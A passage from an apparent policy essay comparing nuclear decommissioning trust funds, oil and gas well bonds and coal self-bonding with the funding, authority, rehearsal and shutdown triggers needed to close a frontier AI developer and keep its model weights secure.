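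Every nuclear reactor closes eventually, and dismantling one earns nothing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires owners to show, while a reactor is still running, that the money to dismantle it will be available. Most owners build up a trust fund outside their control, so they can't spend the money on anything else. Many utilities collected the contributions through customers' electricity bills.

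The NRC sets the minimum by formula. For a large pressurised water reactor, the commonest American type, the starting point is $105 million in 1986 prices, multiplied by

0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, each as a multiple of its 1986 level. If labour and energy now cost three times as much and burial twelve times as much, the multiplier is 4.98 and the minimum is about $523 million. A sum fixed at 1986 prices would now cover only a fifth of that.

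Owners report their fund balances every two years, and every year once closure is less than five years away. They may generally assume the fund will grow by 2 per cent a year above inflation. An owner whose fund falls short must make up the difference, for example by paying in more or providing a guarantee.

This system has worked fairly well. After share prices fell in 2008, the funds for about a quarter of the country's 104 reactors were too small, but the regular reports showed this while most owners still had years to respond. Since the 1990s, companies have dismantled several large plants, including Maine Yankee and Trojan in Oregon. No owner of a large commercial reactor has yet left federal taxpayers to pay for dismantling it.

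The minimum is often too low. In 2012 Congress's auditors compared it with detailed estimates for 12 reactors, and for five it covered only 57 to 76 per cent of the expected cost. It also leaves out the storage of spent fuel. When Vermont Yankee closed in 2014, its fund held roughly half of the $1.24 billion its owner expected to need, including for fuel storage. The owner planned to wait for decades while the fund grew and the radioactivity declined. In 2019 it sold the plant to a company that promised to finish much sooner.

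The funds are also meant for planned closures rather than accidents. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island after the 1979 accident cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only $300 million of insurance for such damage. The NRC now requires separate insurance for cleaning up a site after an accident.

### Where clean-up bonds fell short

Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land must post a bond, which the government can use to plug a company's wells if the company disappears. For more than 60 years the minimum was $10,000 per lease, or $25,000 for all of a company's leases in one state. By 2018 the bonds were worth an average of $2,122 per well, according to Congress's auditors, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost from about $20,000 to $145,000.

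A company with 100 wells in one state, all among the cheapest to clean up, could therefore owe $2 million of work against a $25,000 bond, and would save money by abandoning them. In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion to deal with abandoned wells nationwide. The government raised the minimum bond to $150,000 per lease in 2024.

Coal mining is an even closer warning for AI. Some states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs based on their balance sheets, without setting money aside. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had $411 million of these guarantees in Wyoming. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million during the bankruptcy. A frontier developer's promise to pay for its own orderly closure would be the same kind of guarantee, and would lose its value when the developer failed, which is when it would be needed.

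### What an AI developer has in place

#### Money set aside

The reactor funds work because the owner can't spend the money before decommissioning, and Credit Suisse's plan was workable because its bondholders could absorb losses. SVB had no such long-term debt. No frontier developer has disclosed a fund for its own closure. Guarding Norwell's weights and detecting misuse for a year would cost $720 million. Setting aside 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would raise that in a little over a year. The required sum should rise with security costs, or it will become too small to cover them, as happened with the oil bonds.

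A bail-in would be harder to copy. Anthropic owes far more to its computing suppliers than to lenders, so the suppliers would have to agree beforehand to accept shares in place of some payments. They might charge more in return.

#### An authority able to act

The FDIC can take control of a failed bank, replace its managers and sell it without asking shareholders, but nobody has that power over an AI developer. If one filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a judge would mostly rule on what the company and its creditors proposed. The government can order a model off the market, as it did in June 2026, but it has no established way to put someone in charge of a failed lab's security team. Mehta's AI version of living wills doesn't provide one either. The lack of this authority is probably the most serious gap, and a lab can't fill it by itself.

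#### Rehearsal

No AI company has publicly described an exercise in closing a lab or handing its weights to a new guardian. SVB's experience suggests that such an exercise should include the people who would do the work, such as cloud engineers and any outside trustee, and that they should be able to read the plan well beforehand.

#### A test that starts the plan

Bank regulators can close a bank that can't pay its depositors, and a reactor owner has to tell the NRC when it shuts down for good. AI developers' capability thresholds don't cover when a company should start closing. A threshold based on remaining cash would be easy to write, but one based on safety is harder because staff may misread the signs, as OpenAI's responders did before the break-in at Hugging Face. With either threshold, the plan should still work with a day's notice, because the FDIC allowed 90 days for final preparations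 and had only one day.

### Where the comparison stops

A lab that met all these conditions would still have problems that banks and reactor owners don't. When the FDIC sells a failed bank's loans, only the buyer owns them afterward. Model weights can be in several places at once, so a careful sale achieves little if a departing employee has kept a copy. The new guardian would need evidence of where every copy had been, which the lab would have to collect while it still had its security staff.

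AI capabilities also change within months. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for its whole life, so a formula from the 1980s is still useful. The largest US banks file living wills every two years, but a lab's two-year-old plan might describe models it no longer sells and leave out the most dangerous one it has. Updating the plan before each major release would be better, but a regulator that took four months to review it, as the FDIC did, might finish after the next model was out.

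Rapid change in AI could shorten the time a lab needs to guard an old model. If freely downloadable models catch up within a year or so, as estimates in the Singapore Consensus suggest, the old model becomes less worth stealing, and the lab might need to pay for guards for only a few years, while a reactor site can need them for decades. This reasoning would not apply to a model with a rare and dangerous ability that nobody had released.

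Finally, a fund can repay a bank's depositors in full, leaving them with very little loss, and it can pay to dismantle a reactor. But if a stolen AI model helped someone start an epidemic, a fund could pay for treatment and compensate families, but it couldn't bring back the dead. A developer's reserve should therefore pay for guarding and shutting down its models before it compensates customers.
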